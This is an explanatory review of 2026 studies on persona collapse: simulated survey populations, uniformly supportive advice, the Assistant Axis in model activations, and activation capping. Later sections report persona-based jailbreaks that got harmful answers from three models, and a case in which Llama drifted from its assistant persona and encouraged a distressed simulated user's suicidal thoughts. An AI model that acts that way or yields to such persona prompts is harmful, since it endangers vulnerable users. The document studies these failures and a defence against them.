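A model can play each character recognisably and still produce an unrealistic population. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this persona collapse in *The Chameleon's Limit*. They created 1,144 fictional people from 26 attributes, such as age, country, politics and hobbies, and had eight post-trained models answer as each of them. One task was a 44-question personality test, which 2,058 people in the United States had also taken. Another was to rate 131 moral scenarios.

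To measure coverage on the personality test, the researchers drew a small region around each real person's answers and calculated the share of regions that contained at least one simulated person's answers. They also estimated how many independent ways neighbouring sets of answers vary (the number of dimensions) and the effective number of options used on each five-point question.

| | Coverage | Dimensions | Options: personality | Options: moral |
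|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 14.4 | 3.69 | – |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.47 | 5.3 | 3.36 | 2.99 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.80 | 7.3 | 2.98 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.44 | 5.8 | 3.02 | 2.01 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 0.64 | 5.1 | 3.23 | 1.83 |
| CoSER-Llama, 8B | 0.16 | 4.6 | 1.36 | 4.27 |

Qwen3-4B gave nearly the same moral judgments whichever person it was playing, and on 17 of the 131 scenarios all 1,144 answers were identical. But it covered more of the human range on the personality test than any other model. On both coverage and moral options, the distilled 4B and 30B models fall on either side of the 32B model, which had the full reinforcement learning recipe, so the results don't connect collapse to distillation. Xiao and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell how much of the collapse comes from post-training.

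The models followed their descriptions. When a profile specified a low, neutral or high level of a trait, Qwen3-32B's answers correlated with the assigned level at 0.94. But the models also exaggerated the trait. The average gap between "high" and "low" characters was 13.7 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for typical differences between groups of people. This comparison overstates the problem, because people chosen from opposite ends of a trait would also differ enormously. Still, a simulated population of such characters would have too few people between the extremes. In Psych-201, descriptions of participants had almost no effect on predictions, so a description can strongly change a model's behaviour without helping it predict what people do.

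Training a model to play characters made the problem worse on the personality questions. CoSER-Llama, which is Llama 3.1 8B further fine-tuned on characters from literature, chose the middle option on 84% of those questions. But it used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral scenarios, so one task isn't enough to tell whether a model has collapsed. Turning off Qwen3-32B's reasoning left its coverage at 0.64, which fits the finding that Olmo 3's Think model stayed uniform without its visible reasoning.

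### Advice in one voice

Collapse can also affect the model's own voice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, collected 1,281 requests for advice from Reddit, along with the top-rated human reply to each. A language model rated how comforting or confrontational each reply was, and how far it helped the person see the situation clearly and make their own decision. Combining the two ratings gives five personas, including a supportive guide, a constructive challenger and a harsh cynic.

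People acted as a supportive guide in 74% of replies about domestic violence, but in only 7% of replies to posters whom other readers had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Three frontier models acted as a supportive guide for over 90% of requests, according to the main judge. The exact share depends heavily on the judge, as the table shows.

| Judge | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
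|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 46% | 100% | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 79% | 63% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 15% | 92% | 75% | 65% |

All three judges agree that the models are far more uniformly supportive than people, but they differ on whether the models have lost nearly every other persona.

Kumar and colleagues then looked for the source in the Instruct checkpoints of Olmo 3, a largely distilled lineage. With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the supportive share was 27% in the base model, 70% after fine-tuning and 74% at the end of training. The other judges gave lower figures but also found a large rise, though only GPT-5.4-nano found that the overall variety of personas fell. The base model's variety did not make it a better adviser, because its choice of persona matched the human reply barely more often than chance.

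Asking a model to choose a suitable approach before writing made the problem worse. The share of supportive replies rose in all three small open assistants tested, from 74% to 88% for Olmo 3. The researchers suggest that deliberating brings out the model's default version of a helpful reply, which is supportive. When a prompt described the approach the human had taken, between 60% and 82% of replies were still supportive.

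The proposed repair, Inverse-Process Distillation, is an unusual form of trace distillation because the teacher writes only the reasoning. The answer is the human reply, and the teacher works backwards from it to what an adviser must have noticed. The teacher quotes cues from the post, states what the person needs, and explains how those lead to a certain kind of reply. The student then learns to write this reasoning followed by the human reply. Kumar and colleagues treat the reconstructed reasoning as a training aid, since it may not match how the human adviser thought.

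After Inverse-Process Distillation on 6,610 examples, Olmo 3 used an effective 4.4 personas, up from 2.3, and its JS divergence from the human mix of personas fell from 0.106 to 0.040. Most of this improvement didn't depend on the teacher, since fine-tuning on the human replies alone raised the effective number to 4.2 and improved the match between persona and situation almost as much. Both methods also taught the model to be harsh. When the human reply had been a constructive challenge, the model acted as a harsh cynic 57% of the time after Inverse-Process Distillation and 64% of the time after training on replies alone.

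People with experience of giving advice preferred the original model's replies. In blind ratings, the fine-tuned models scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points lower on seven-point scales for tone, understanding and honesty, and raters considered their advice more harmful. Raters ranked a fine-tuned model's reply above the original's only about a quarter of the time, even when asked what would help most in the long term. These results show that matching the human distribution can copy its faults, because a top-rated Reddit comment isn't always good advice. They don't establish that constant support is best, since the raters weren't the people who needed the advice and the fine-tuned replies were only about half as long. Kumar and colleagues have since switched to fine-tuning a model on replies it writes itself with the human reply as a guide, followed by reinforcement learning for quality.

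### The Assistant Axis

Prompts and fine-tuning can show that a model favours one persona, but not how the model represents it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looks for the assistant persona in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation over its ordinary replies as an assistant minus its average over all the roles it fully adopted. To compute it, researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions under several prompts for each role. They kept the replies in which the model had taken on the role and averaged the activations over each role's replies.

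Suppose a toy model has only two activations. The assistant's average is (4, 1), and three roles have averages of (0, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The mean of the three roles is (1, 1), and subtracting it from the assistant's average gives the axis, (3, 0). Only the first activation separates the assistant from the average role, so a reply with a higher first activation is more assistant-like.

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles varied most, without using the assistant's replies. This direction was close to the Assistant Axis, with roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and roles such as bard and ghost at the other. The order of the roles was very similar in all three models.

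Adding the axis to the activations or subtracting it changes behaviour as expected. When told it was an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen3-32B said Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant end of the axis, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Steering the models further often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

The axis also affects base models. When it was extracted from the assistant versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added to the corresponding base models, their continuations of phrases such as "My job is to" described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters that the base model already represents, as the persona selection model would predict.

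### Drift and capping

Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with language models playing the users. The models being tested stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but moved away when users discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10% of the change since the previous turn. So the drift is mostly a response to what the user has just said, and ordinary practical questions can bring the model back.

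A model's persona may be less stable in longer coding sessions than these conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu et al., 2026) reports that after hours of debugging with software tools, a model that had first denied having preferences might say it preferred Python.

Models rarely gave harmful answers when they were close to the assistant persona, and did so more often when they were far from it. In one conversation, Llama drifted away from the persona while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. But leaving the assistant persona isn't harmful in itself, since angel and demon personas are about equally far from it.

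Activation capping prevents such drift by setting a minimum position on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation vector, v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ is the minimum allowed position. In the toy model, v is (1, 0). If τ is 3, an activation of (2, 5) becomes (3, 5) and one of (3.5, 5) stays the same, whereas ordinary steering would shift both.

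Capping at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 prevented nearly 60% of harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get round safety training. Scores for instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed. The researchers chose the settings using these same tests, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. They also didn't measure how well a capped model writes fiction or simulates survey respondents, the uses that capping seems most likely to harm.

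Lu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B with its reasoning turned off and tested no trace-distilled students, so their results don't show whether heavy distillation makes it harder to steer a model away from the assistant persona. Finding the axis in DeepSeek's students and their base models would test this directly.

### How stable a persona should be

A stable persona makes a model easier to test and safer for vulnerable users to use unsupervised. Persona-based attacks got harmful answers from the three models in the Assistant Axis study 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same requests without a persona. The advice raters' preference for the default also suggests that many people like a consistently supportive assistant.

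The same stability is a defect when the model has to represent other people. A researcher simulating a survey needs respondents who disagree in realistic proportions, and a person asking about a contested issue may need to hear several positions argued well. A model that answers only in one supportive voice is poorly suited to both uses, and it can also fail a person asking for advice who needs to hear that they are wrong.

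Heavy distillation doesn't reliably provide the benefits of stability. Qwen3-14B's assistant had lost much of its ability to match other people's answers, while trace-distilled students such as OpenThinker-32B had lost much of the assistant's reliability. Capping can provide some stability without changing the weights, and developers can switch it off for fiction or simulation. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers may need separate models for chat and for representing many people, or a way to combine the two when generating text. Either approach requires a model that has kept its breadth, and companies with closed models rarely give outsiders access to the base model.
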